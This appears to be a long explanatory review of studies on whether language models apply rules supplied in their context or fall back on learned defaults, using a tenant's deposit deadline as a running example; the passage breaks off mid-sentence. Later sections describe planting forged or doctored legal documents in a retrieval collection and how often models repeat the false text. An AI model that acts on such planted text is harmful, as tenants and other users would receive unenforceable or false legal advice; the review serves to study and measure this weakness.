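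Another prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

The full set, called ReasoningTrap, has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. For the mathematics problems, a language model proposed five changes to each of 220 competition questions. The researchers kept the 84 of these 1,100 altered problems that were consistent and solvable and had a new answer.

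Jang and colleagues also tried to separate misunderstanding from overriding. They used another model to judge whether the early part of each response had taken in the changed condition, and then calculated accuracy among the responses that had:

$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\text{responses that took in the condition and were correct}}{\text{responses that took in the condition}}$$

If 80 of 100 responses recognize the condition and 40 of those are correct, the score is 50%. The other 40 may be cases of prior override, although some will be ordinary mathematical mistakes.

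On altered problems from AIME, an American school math competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B registered the altered condition in 81.8% of responses, compared with 75.6% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its counterpart without long reasoning. But of the responses that registered the condition, only 49.2% of QwQ's were correct, compared with 59.1% of Qwen2.5's. The error ranges overlap, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that training a model to reason makes it more likely to override a condition it has registered.

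The researchers compared each paragraph of a response with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy fell sharply only when more than about 40% of a response's paragraphs were closer to the original solution. In the reasoning models' wrong responses, that share tended to grow as the response continued, so a model could start with the altered condition and gradually return to the original solution.

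### Premises that contradict what a model knows

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (June 2025) measured how performance changes as a premise moves further from a model's stored knowledge. Each question was whether one event causes another, so guessing would be right half the time. When the premise repeated part of that knowledge, such as that heavy rain causes flooding, accuracy was between 90% and 100%.

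Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o and, in a later version of the study, GPT-5 with extended reasoning got 60 to 75% of answers right when the premise added something new. For example, one premise was that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether rain improves his health. Accuracy fell to nearly 50% when the premise contradicted the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised accuracy to about 90% for new premises, but only slightly for contradictory ones.

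The study describes responses that switched between the learned fact and the premise, which is consistent with a score near 50%. If the prior pointed to the wrong answer every time, a model that always kept it would score zero. An operator can easily catch an assistant that gives the general norm to every tenant in testing, but one that gives it to half of them could pass a short test by luck.

Some of the questions were also unclear. In one, the model read that heavy rain causes deserts to expand and had to say whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth. Larger deserts may suit cacti, but heavy rain can still rot them. A deposit ordinance is much less ambiguous, so these scores are a poor guide to how often a model would misapply one.

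### What newer models do with altered riddles

The 2025 results are for older models, and later evidence is mixed. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each while keeping most of the wording. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is consistent with a one-night stay.

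Nine models answered each riddle and each altered version ten times. They solved 84.9% of the originals but 50.7% of the altered versions. A hundred people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions, so the alterations did not make the riddles harder, at least for people. Doyle and Tucker's state-law experiment lacked this kind of check.

When the models got altered riddles wrong, they were looking for a trick that was no longer there in 90.8% of cases. To measure how well the models had memorized the original riddles, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

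| | Original riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Originals recited almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. With each extra standard deviation of recall, the odds of solving the altered version fell by 24%, enough to lower a 50% chance to about 43%.

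But memorization alone didn't determine the results. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same share of riddles, yet Gemini solved far more of the altered ones. A model can memorize the familiar version of a riddle and still recognize an altered one. This is encouraging for anyone who needs a model to follow a local exception, because nobody can remove the general norm from its memory.

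The study's design also made mistakes easy. Many of the altered versions still ended with "How is that possible?", which suggests there is a trick, and the models had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, and some would probably have done better with it.

The atomic chess experiment supports that guess, since more reasoning reduced the losses of both models. This does not necessarily contradict Jang and colleagues, who compared two differently trained models, while Co and Konuganti varied how much reasoning the same model did. More reasoning gives a model more chances both to detect the changed rule and to stray from it. In the newer models, the first effect seems larger.

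### Invented laws, products and procedures

An organisation's rulebook, unlike a riddle or a chess position, may run to dozens of pages, and one answer may depend on several of its provisions. In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), of Tencent and Fudan University, released CL-bench, which tests whether models can learn from long documents and use what they learn. Experts wrote 500 contexts, including the legal system of a fictional country, manuals for imaginary products and the rules of new games. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks based on these contexts, such as deciding a case under the invented law. About half of the tasks depend on earlier ones in the same conversation.

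The context contains everything a model needs, so search failures can't affect the result. Without the contexts, the model the researchers used for this check solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Running it with high instead of low reasoning effort added only 2.5 percentage points.

By June 2026, the highest overall score on Wizwand's *CL-Bench* page, which collects published results, was 25.8%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best model today would probably score higher.

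The results for law are more encouraging than the overall score. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying explicit provisions of a legal code or regulation, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Models did worse when they had to advise on a dispute, which involves weighing evidence and deciding which principles matter. A question about a deposit deadline looks more like applying explicit provisions, unless the landlord and tenant disagree about when the tenant moved out.

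### Why "context ignored" doesn't mean prior override

Dou and colleagues labelled 55.3% of GPT-5.1's failures "context ignored" and 61.5% "context misused". At least 16.8% of the failures must have had both labels. The "context ignored" label covers much more than answering from training, so the 55.3% figure doesn't measure how often the model did that.

In one task, a user asked for urgent delivery of hazardous goods by drone and demanded a function that would bypass the safety checks. The manual, written for a fictional company, contained no such function. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but left out a required request for airspace and the details of the drone and its destination. The model omitted instructions it had been given, and nothing suggests that it was substituting a different rule about drones.

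CL-bench wasn't designed to test whether a competing rule was involved or whether the model could state the rule it was given, so its results can't show when a model's prior knowledge overrode that rule. Some contexts change real facts or definitions and so conflict with what models know, while others describe things with no familiar equivalent. The near-zero score without the contexts shows that the tasks depend on them, but it doesn't show what the models would have said instead.

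Ignoring the context could mean overriding a local rule or overlooking it. If an invented country's law sets a 23-day deposit deadline, a model that answers 30 days may have overridden the law, while one that writes a sensible letter to the landlord but forgets the deadline has overlooked it. A checklist compiled from the law might catch the forgotten deadline, but a model with a strong prior could still fill in the wrong number.

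### How all-or-nothing grading lowers the score

Experts wrote a list of yes-or-no checks for each CL-bench task, 16.6 on average, and a model solves a task only if its answer passes every one. If a model passed each check independently with probability $q$, its chance of solving an average task would be about $q^{16.6}$. Even a very high value of $q$ gives a low score:

$$0.92^{16.6} \approx 0.25$$

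So a model could meet 92% of the requirements and still solve only a quarter of the tasks. Actual results differ somewhat, because a model that misunderstands a document tends to fail many checks at once. *Wizwand's Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)* lists six systems built on GPT-5-mini. The best solved 26% of its tasks and passed 63.4% of the individual checks, while the lowest scores on those two measures were 12% and 51%.

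Some of the checks also have little to do with following a rule. More than a third of GPT-5.1's failures included a formatting error. An answer that applied the fictional law correctly but used the wrong format would count as unsolved, just like an answer that invented the law.

Strict grading still makes sense for some purposes, since a notice with the right deadline and the wrong address may be useless to a tenant. But a score of 23.7% doesn't mean that a model ignores three-quarters of what it reads, and it is even weaker evidence of how often a model applies a rule it learned in training instead of the one it was given.

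### A long rulebook that the model already knows

The Bluebook is the standard guide to legal citation in the United States, with more than 500 pages of rules on abbreviations, dates and punctuation. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl, 2025) tested five models on 866 citation tasks. Without being given the rules, the models produced fully correct citations 69 to 74% of the time.

Dahl then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a free version of the same rules, about 90,000 tokens long. Its accuracy rose from 71% to 77%, so it made about a fifth fewer errors. Most of the gain came on statutes, books and articles, and the signal words that show how a source supports a claim.

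The Bluebook is a useful comparison because it is the general norm. Its rules mostly agree with what a model has learned about American citations, so competing rules can't explain most of the remaining errors. A model can fail to follow a rulebook simply because the rulebook is long and complicated. Anyone who measures how often an assistant departs from a local rulebook should expect some of these errors even if the model hasn't learned a conflicting rule.

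Memory can still make performance look better than it is. Dahl asked for citations to real cases, then repeated the questions with an invented page number. Three of the five models did better on the real cases, which suggests that they partly remembered the citations instead of building them from the rules. The other two, including Gemini, showed no sign of this.

A few errors do resemble the deposit problem. One citation to a 1909 Kentucky decision used "Ky. Ct. App.", the abbreviation for a lower court. The correct form is "Ky.", because the Court of Appeals was Kentucky's highest court until 1976. In most states a court of appeals sits below a supreme court, so the model may have applied the usual pattern to a local exception, though that alone doesn't make the error a prior override.

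Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and Dahl ran it with extended reasoning switched off. Newer models are likely to get more from the rules, though long rulebooks still cause trouble. The leaderboard page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of tests of professional work, also ranks agents on following a 100-page company handbook while they use office software. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 52.3%. On another Surge AI test, with shorter but interdependent requirements, GPT-6 Astra scored 70.8%. The handbook scores don't distinguish failures caused by following usual business practice instead of the handbook from those caused by using a tool wrongly or missing a page.

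## Which place's law the model thinks applies

An assistant can apply a rule correctly and still give a wrong answer because the rule is from another jurisdiction. A tenant who gets that answer can't tell it apart from one where the assistant was given the local rule but applied the usual one instead.

A model can apply another place's rule for two reasons. The tenant may not have said where she lives, so the model has to assume a place. Or the model may have the rules of several places, from training or fetched documents, and apply the wrong one to her town. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists these as separate kinds of test for legal AI. When the jurisdiction is missing, it recommends that the system give limited procedural information and ask for the details.

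### When the question names no place

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short phrases about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", and left out anything that would identify a country. They put each phrase to seven models in English and in Mandarin Chinese. Four of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, came from American companies, and the other three came from Chinese companies. In each language, each model answered every phrase once with no added instruction, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses by the country whose rules they described.

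With no added instruction, the models often avoided choosing a country. About 24% of responses to English phrases described US rules alone, and most of the others compared several countries or stayed general. For Chinese phrases, 51% of responses described China's rules alone. When told to give a single answer, the models used a US framework for 74.5% of English phrases and a Chinese framework for 53.3% of Chinese phrases. All seven models, including the American ones, were more likely to assume China when the phrase was in Chinese.

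The instruction to give one answer tripled the US share in English and hardly changed the Chinese share. An operator who tells a housing assistant to be brief and definite could get a similar effect by accident. The assistant would still have no information about where the tenant lives, but its replies would no longer mention that the answer depends on location.

The 74.5% isn't an error rate. No one with a real problem sent these phrases, so there was no right country to assume, and the annotator recorded only which country's rules a response described, not whether the description was correct. Real users also give clues, such as a street name or a currency, and can answer a follow-up question. Wang and Suresh don't claim that language alone caused the difference, since the translated wording or hidden instructions from the companies that run the models could have contributed. The study covered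 only two languages and gave the models no documents, so it can't show what a model would assume if given an ordinance. The labels seem sound, because a second annotator agreed on 83% of a sample of 150.

Models also lean towards the United States in languages other than English. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers vary by country, such as the legal drinking age. In the languages other than English, 50% of responses included the US answer, although it would have been right for only 26% of the places where people speak those languages. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the US one, which often did little harm. In 6.5%, the US answer replaced the local one.

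The US answer appeared only 5 percentage points more often than expected on the three questions that the study classes as law. Two of those three have yes-or-no answers, and many countries have the same answer as the United States. On questions about the state and country, which include the drinking age and the length of parental leave, the US answer appeared 30 points more often than expected. A deposit deadline is more like these questions than the three classed as law.

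When several countries share a language, the models favoured the ones with more speakers. Spanish responses over-represented Mexico and Spain and under-represented Honduras and Bolivia. A model is unlikely to assume that a user lives in a small town, so a tenant who lives in one and doesn't name it will almost certainly get a larger place's rule.

Web search doesn't reliably stop models from assuming that a question is about the US. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots and put them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The answers defaulted to US laws, institutions or norms, without any cue in the question, 9.1% of the time without web search and 13.1% with it. The study tested only whether web search reduced this rate, so the rise may be due to chance. Only about 8% of the questions concerned law, and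 the rate for legal questions alone could be quite different.

### Attaching a rule to the wrong place

Jurisdiction binding means attaching each legal conclusion to the legal system it belongs to. A model may have the correct rules for two towns, 14 days in one and 45 in the other, and still give a tenant in the first town the 45-day rule.

In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 55 legal issues that arise in China, California and Germany. They wrote seven sets of facts for each issue and turned them into 6,149 questions on contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. As in Doyle and Tucker's state-law experiment, the facts stay the same while the law changes, but here the model gets the name of the place instead of the text of the rule.

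In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the child's guardian ratifies it. In California, the child may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the contract may need the legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards.

Three tasks use facts like these. In the simplest, the question names one place, say California, and the model has to pick the right conclusion. In the joint task, each option lists a conclusion for all three places, and the model has to pick the option that is right for all three. In the matching task, the model gets a pool of conclusions and has to assign one to each place. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

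| Model | One place named | Joint task | Matching, all three right | Matching, California right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 89.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 77.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the right conclusions and still fail to attach them to the right legal systems. That may well be true of some models, but it poorly explains the scores for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models got at least 98% of the joint task's questions right, and that task already requires matching conclusions to legal systems, because its wrong options were designed to include rules swapped between places.

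In the matching task, GPT-5.6 mostly got either all three places right or none. It assigned the right conclusion to China 47.6% of the time, to California 46.6% and to Germany 50.7%, and it got all three right on 43.7% of questions. If its errors were independent, that last figure would be only about 11% (0.476 × 0.466 × 0.507). The errors are more likely to come from a problem that affects a whole answer, such as a mix-up over option labels or a reply in a format that the scoring didn't accept, than from confusion between similar laws. A model that confused the Chinese and German rules on the membership, which are quite similar, would still have got California right, and Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model, did far better on California than GPT-5.6 did.

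The low scores are even more surprising given how the questions were selected. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer and cited suitable law. Legal reviewers then checked the questions that remained. This filter removed questions that strong models disagree about, so it inflates the near-perfect scores on the two easier tasks. It should have made the matching task easier too, but close successors of two of the three models failed more than half of the matching questions.

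Claude's results are probably a better guide to how large the problem is in a strong model. Its score fell by about 12 points between the joint task and the matching task, and it usually got California right even when it made a mistake elsewhere. The format may also explain some of that drop. Binding errors therefore seem to be real but fairly uncommon in the best models, at least for three legal systems as large as these. Two neighbouring towns with similar names and almost identical ordinances could be harder to tell apart.

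### Right answers with the wrong law cited

A correct conclusion is less useful to a tenant if it comes with the wrong section number, because she can't check it or quote it to her landlord. The CrossLex score for this is called Grounded Joint:

$$GJ = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_n = y_n] \cdot F1_n^{\text{cite}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $\hat{y}_n$ is the model's answer and $y_n$ is the correct one. The term in bold is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. $F1_n^{\text{cite}}$ is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's citations that were right and the share of the required provisions that it cited.

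Suppose the membership question requires two provisions, and a model reaches the right conclusion but cites one of them and one irrelevant provision. It has cited half of the required provisions, and half of its citations are relevant, so it scores 0.5. A wrong conclusion would score zero, however good the citations.

GPT-5.6 scored 59.8% on this measure when the question named one place, compared with 99.6% for its answers alone. On the joint task, it scored 38.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.5%. The models cited from memory, so the scores partly measure how well they remember section numbers, which an assistant with the ordinance in its input could copy.

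Yang and colleagues built a search system that identified the jurisdiction in the question and fetched provisions from its law. The system improved the choice of answers in some settings, but raised Grounded Joint scores only a little. The researchers take this as a sign that models also have trouble connecting the provisions with the right conclusions.

The limited gain from retrieval may be partly due to the search method, BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on Canadian court decisions. BM25 placed 19% of the relevant decisions in its top ten results, compared with 46% for the best system. Statutes may be easier to search than court decisions, but the limited gain doesn't show that the models had the right text and mishandled it.

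Further training was more effective. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on part of CrossLex, citations and Grounded Joint scores improved substantially, and some matched or beat much larger commercial models. However, they split the questions between training and testing by set of facts, not by legal issue, so a model could learn which provisions go with an issue and cite them again when the same issue came up with different facts. This would help an operator who deals with a fixed set of laws, but not one whose laws keep changing.

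For the housing assistant, a tester can separate a binding error from a prior override by supplying two ordinances with different limits, neither of them the usual one. Suppose the tenant's town allows 14 days, the next town allows 45, and the general norm is 30. If the model answers 45, it has probably attached the next town's rule to the tenant's town. If it answers 30, the prior is the more likely source. If the next town allowed 30 days, both faults would produce the same answer.

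### What naming the place fixes

Naming the place often lets a model give the right local answer without having to guess. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, answered orange, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Across seven models and several languages, scores on questions about local culture were usually more than 10 points higher with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" than with the local language alone. Even a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap. These were older models and the questions weren't legal, but the result suggests that putting the town's name in an ordinance's heading might help a model identify the right place.

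Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask for the location when it's missing, or state at the start of its answer which country's rules it is using. A housing assistant could ask for the town before it searches, and an operator could then filter the documents by place.

Models sometimes give the US answer even when the question names another place. When Mor-Lan and colleagues added a line such as "Locale: Mexico" to each question, the US answer made up a larger share of the errors of more accurate models. A more accurate model can still give the US answer less often overall, because it makes fewer errors. Suppose one model gets 70% of questions right and gives the US answer in a fifth of its errors, while another gets 95% right and does so in three-fifths of its errors. The first gives a wrong US answer on 6% of questions and the second on 3%. The finding suggests that as models make fewer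 mistakes of other kinds, the US answer accounts for more of the errors that remain, much as one would expect if common rules crowd out rarer ones. These errors can't count as prior overrides because the models weren't given the text of the local law.

Naming a place also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. *Place Matters* tested three models from late 2024 on 100 everyday legal questions, asking each question for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers checked whether the models had accurately summarised the provisions they cited. The error rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Serious errors rose from 24% in Los Angeles to 46% in Sydney.

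One question came from a tenant who had waited 45 days to get her deposit back. For Los Angeles, a model correctly gave California's 21-day limit but cited the subsection just before the right one, which the lawyers counted as a minor error. The models did much worse on Sydney's tenancy law. All 32 answers that cited the New South Wales tenancy act contained an error, compared with 39% of the 33 that cited Australia's federal employment act. The models had usually cited a real law from the right place but got its contents wrong. That looks like weak memory of a rarely discussed law, which fetching the text should largely correct.

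Retrieving the local law isn't always enough, even when the question names the state. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested legal research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 American states. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, when answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. STARA, a tool that some of the researchers helped build, scored 83%. Its score rose to 92% after they corrected omissions in the answer key, which came from government lawyers. The researchers concentrated those corrections on STARA's answers, so the commercial tools may be somewhat better than their scores suggest.

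Afane and colleagues found errors across the tools, including missed provisions, confusion between related legal concepts and misread exceptions. Westlaw AI, for instance, wrongly reported that Alaska may deduct overpaid food benefits from unemployment payments, and cited unrelated sections of the law. It may have attributed to Alaska a power that other states have, or just misread what it found.

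## When the supplied rule should not be followed

The deposit example assumes that the town's ordinance is valid and covers the tenant. If either assumption is false, 30 days may be the right answer, and an assistant that repeats the ordinance gives her a deadline she can't enforce.

### How lawyers rank conflicting rules

Lawyers have three traditional principles for choosing between conflicting rules. *Lex specialis* selects the more specific rule, *lex superior* the rule from the higher authority, and *lex posterior* the more recent one. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of ways to check business processes against legal rules, defines all three.

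Suppose state law gives landlords 30 days but lets towns set their own limits. The town's 14-day ordinance applies because it is more specific than the statewide statute. If the statute instead forbids towns to set a limit shorter than 30 days, it overrides the ordinance because state law has higher authority, and the landlord has 30 days even though the ordinance is still on the town's website. If the town council replaced the 14-day limit with a 21-day one last January, the later rule applies and the landlord has 21 days.

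The principles can also conflict. Suppose the ordinance dates from 2015, and the state passed a 30-day rule in 2024 that doesn't mention towns. The ordinance is more specific, but the statute is newer and comes from a higher authority. A court would probably ask what the legislature intended. If the statute only sets an outer limit, a landlord who pays within 14 days obeys both rules, and there may be no conflict. If it guarantees every landlord 30 days, the ordinance is invalid.

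None of that is in the ordinance. An assistant that sees only the ordinance has to know the statute from training or find it in another document, so its learned knowledge sometimes prevents a wrong answer.

### The right law from the wrong date

A search may return a limit that the council has since repealed. The text is genuine and comes from the right town, and unless it includes dates, nothing in it shows that the limit no longer applies.

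Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested the reverse mistake, in which the system retrieves the current text when an older version applies. They used French tax law, which changes every year. Article 219 of the tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. Successive versions of an article often differ by a single number, so a search that compares wording can hardly distinguish them.

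Eleven models answered 209 questions about more obscure amounts on particular dates. On average, they gave the right article and amount 3.0% of the time with no text, and 2.7% of the time with the current version of the right article. This rose to 98.3% when a search system found the article and then selected the version in force on the date in question.

The low scores largely result from how Cymbler and colleagues chose the questions. They dropped any question that one of the models had answered from memory in four attempts, and for all but one of the questions they kept, the current text doesn't contain the right amount. So 2.7% isn't an estimate of how often legal assistants get dates wrong. The high score is more informative, although 84% of the questions included the article number, which made the search easier. Every model scored at least 95% once it had the right version.

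Distrusting the current text would not have helped these models much, because they didn't remember the old amounts either. Usually, the most they could have done was notice that the text came from the wrong period and decline to answer. The scoring doesn't show how often they did this, because it treats a refusal the same as a wrong amount.

### A statute without the ruling that limits it

A court might rule that the ordinance's 14 days start only when the tenant gives her landlord a forwarding address. The ruling would not change the ordinance's wording, so an assistant that fetches only the ordinance may give her a date that is too early.

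Murugapandian (2026) studied this problem in *Judgement Day* by having GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 239 questions from LegalBench, first without documents and then with passages from a legal database. The search system could return statutes and rules, but it withheld a court decision that limits them. For questions on hearsay, it could return the Federal Rules of Evidence but not *Crawford v. Washington*, in which the Supreme Court barred some out-of-court statements from criminal trials even when the rules would admit them.

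Overall accuracy fell from 87% without documents to 78% with the incomplete set. Nearly all of the drop came from hearsay, where accuracy fell from 77% to 56%. Accuracy didn't change on trademarks, where no ruling overrides the definitions, and it fell by 2 points on whether a court has power over a defendant. In *Reasoning Over Recall*, Murugapandian argues that the models recalled *Crawford* when they had no documents, but disregarded it once they were given the text of a rule.

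That explanation doesn't fit the answer key. According to Hazy Research's *hearsay* page, which documents this LegalBench task, the questions test only whether a statement meets the definition of hearsay, and the key doesn't account for the exceptions. *Crawford* concerns whether a court may admit a statement, so it shouldn't change the right answer to any of these questions.

The drop still needs explaining, and it is probably too large to be chance, although Murugapandian ran no statistical tests. The passages may have led the models to answer a different question. A shout of alarm repeated in court can be hearsay and also admissible under an exception. A model that has just read about the exception might answer that the statement isn't hearsay. Another run with both the rules and *Crawford* in the input would help distinguish between the explanations. If the missing ruling caused the errors,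 supplying it should restore the lost accuracy.

So the experiment is decent evidence that a relevant-looking passage can make answers worse, but weak evidence about missing precedent. The drop in accuracy also depended on the instructions. It was as large as 12.1 points when the prompt told a model to interpret the law strictly by its ordinary meaning, and as small as 3.8 when it told the model to consider fairness and practical effects.

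*Evaluating Structure-Aware Retrieval and Safety in Statute-Centric Legal QA* (Chae et al., 2026) reports that models with extra training in a specialist field were more likely to make things up when the search had missed a key provision.

### A rule from the wrong town

The search may return a neighboring town's ordinance, whose 45-day limit is valid there but doesn't apply to this tenant. The assistant has to check that the document covers the place in the question before it uses the rule. An attentive reader would do this without thinking, but models often apply a rule just because it is in the prompt.

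*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related judgement with 3,500 prompts that teach a false rule. In one, a user claims that the force on an object is its mass times its final speed, divided by the time taken, and gives three worked examples. The user then asks for the actual net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The user's rule gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8.

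The main score, the Reality Rate, is the share of answers that follow the true rule, excluding answers that match neither rule. It is calculated like the memorization ratio. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.1%, the best of six recent models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.6%. Some of these failures may result from cooperating with the user, who seems to want a fourth answer in the same style after supplying three worked examples.

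Li and colleagues then trained smaller models to judge whether a rule applies. Each pair of prompts asked the same question, but one gave examples of the valid rule and the other gave examples of a private or abandoned rule that leads to a different answer. The prompts didn't label which rule was valid, and the models learned only from the correct final answer. The Reality Rate rose from 20.5% to 43.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 24.1% to 36.9% for Qwen3-14B, and from 27.5% to 34.0% for Qwen3-8B. It didn't improve for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. The trained models also got better at learning valid rules from examples, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore their prompts.

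Despite these gains, the trained models still followed the false rule more often than the true one. The training also differs from what a housing assistant needs, because the correct answer within each pair is the same whichever rule the examples show. For deposits, the correct answer has to change with the local rule, from 14 days in this town to 45 in the next and 30 where no ordinance applies. A model could do well on the physics question by trusting textbooks over strange theories, and the same habit would make it reject unusual but valid ordinances.

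Li and colleagues checked for a simple version of this problem. They stated that a rule applied to the question and described it as either private or official. The trained Qwen3-8B gave the same answer under both descriptions 96.8% of the time, so it wasn't just rejecting anything labelled private. But this only measures consistency, and a town would also want to know how often the model applied an unusual rule that was in force.

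### Jokes and planted documents

In May 2024, Google's search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham and Tran recount that the advice matched its sources, a joke on a forum and a satirical article. A model's learned knowledge helps in such cases, because almost any model has learned that people don't eat rocks.

A planted rule is harder to detect if it is believable. Suppose someone adds a forged amendment to the town's document collection, giving landlords 60 days to return deposits. That deadline is plausible, and a model that has learned to expect local exceptions has little basis for rejecting it.

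In the 2026 study that contrasts law with medicine, Molfetta and colleagues measured how much doctored documents mislead models about European Union law. They built 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered the questions with no documents, with the genuine acts, and with doctored versions that had false dates, altered exceptions or reversed relationships between provisions. The prompt allowed the models to discount text that seemed misleading. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last column gives the results for doctored medical texts.

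| Model | Law, no documents | Law, genuine documents | Law, doctored documents | Medicine, doctored documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

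Random guessing among four options would score 25%. Most models scored lower than that on the doctored legal documents, so the false text was leading them to wrong answers. Even when only 20% of the text was altered, GPT-OSS 20B scored 35.7% on the legal questions, well below its score with no documents.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models resist misleading legal text less well. The three models that scored highest with genuine documents did score lowest with doctored ones, but the trend is uneven. Qwen3 8B resisted slightly better than Qwen3 4B, and the two GPT-OSS models were almost identical despite a sixfold difference in size. In medicine, the two GPT-OSS models resisted far better than the smaller models did. Llama 3.1 8B, which accounts for much of the apparent trend in law, also gained least from genuine documents, so it may have been less influenced by documents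 of either kind. If so, the stronger models do worse with forged statutes because they read any statute they are given more carefully, which helps them when the statute is genuine.

Telling a model to check a passage before relying on it can make the model more likely to repeat the passage's errors. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asked models about news events and supplied passages with planted false answers. One prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. The other told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from the passage or decline. For events before its training ended, o4-mini gave the planted answer 33.9% of the time under the first prompt and 87.0% under the second. For GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8%.

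The second prompt combines checking with a rule that the passage takes precedence, and a plausible falsehood can pass the check. The prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mainly because the model declined to answer. But for events after training ended, which the models knew little about, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer more than 90% of the time under both prompts.

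A third prompt warned the models that passages might be misleading and told them to put their own knowledge first. For the older events, it restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. This instruction worked very well for news, but it would work poorly for the housing assistant because it would, in effect, tell the model to answer with the usual 30 days instead of the local rule.

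### Should an assistant follow its documents or weigh them?

People who build these systems disagree about who should deal with bad documents. Some think the assistant should follow the documents it receives and leave their quality to whoever maintains the collection.

The best argument for this view is that a model can't recognise a bad rule by its being unusual, because valid local exceptions are unusual too. The town clerk has better evidence, such as the date of each ordinance, the area it covers and any later amendment. The clerk can also correct a mistake once for everyone, and a tenant who gets a wrong answer can trace it to a document. The French tax experiment supports this division of labour, since its models answered almost every question correctly when given the right version of the law.

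Pham and Tran argue for weighing both sources and keeping both visible in the answer. Their case begins with a simple score, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and a refusal earns 0. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions for which the supplied text is right. Any system that treats text the same way in every deployment has an average score of

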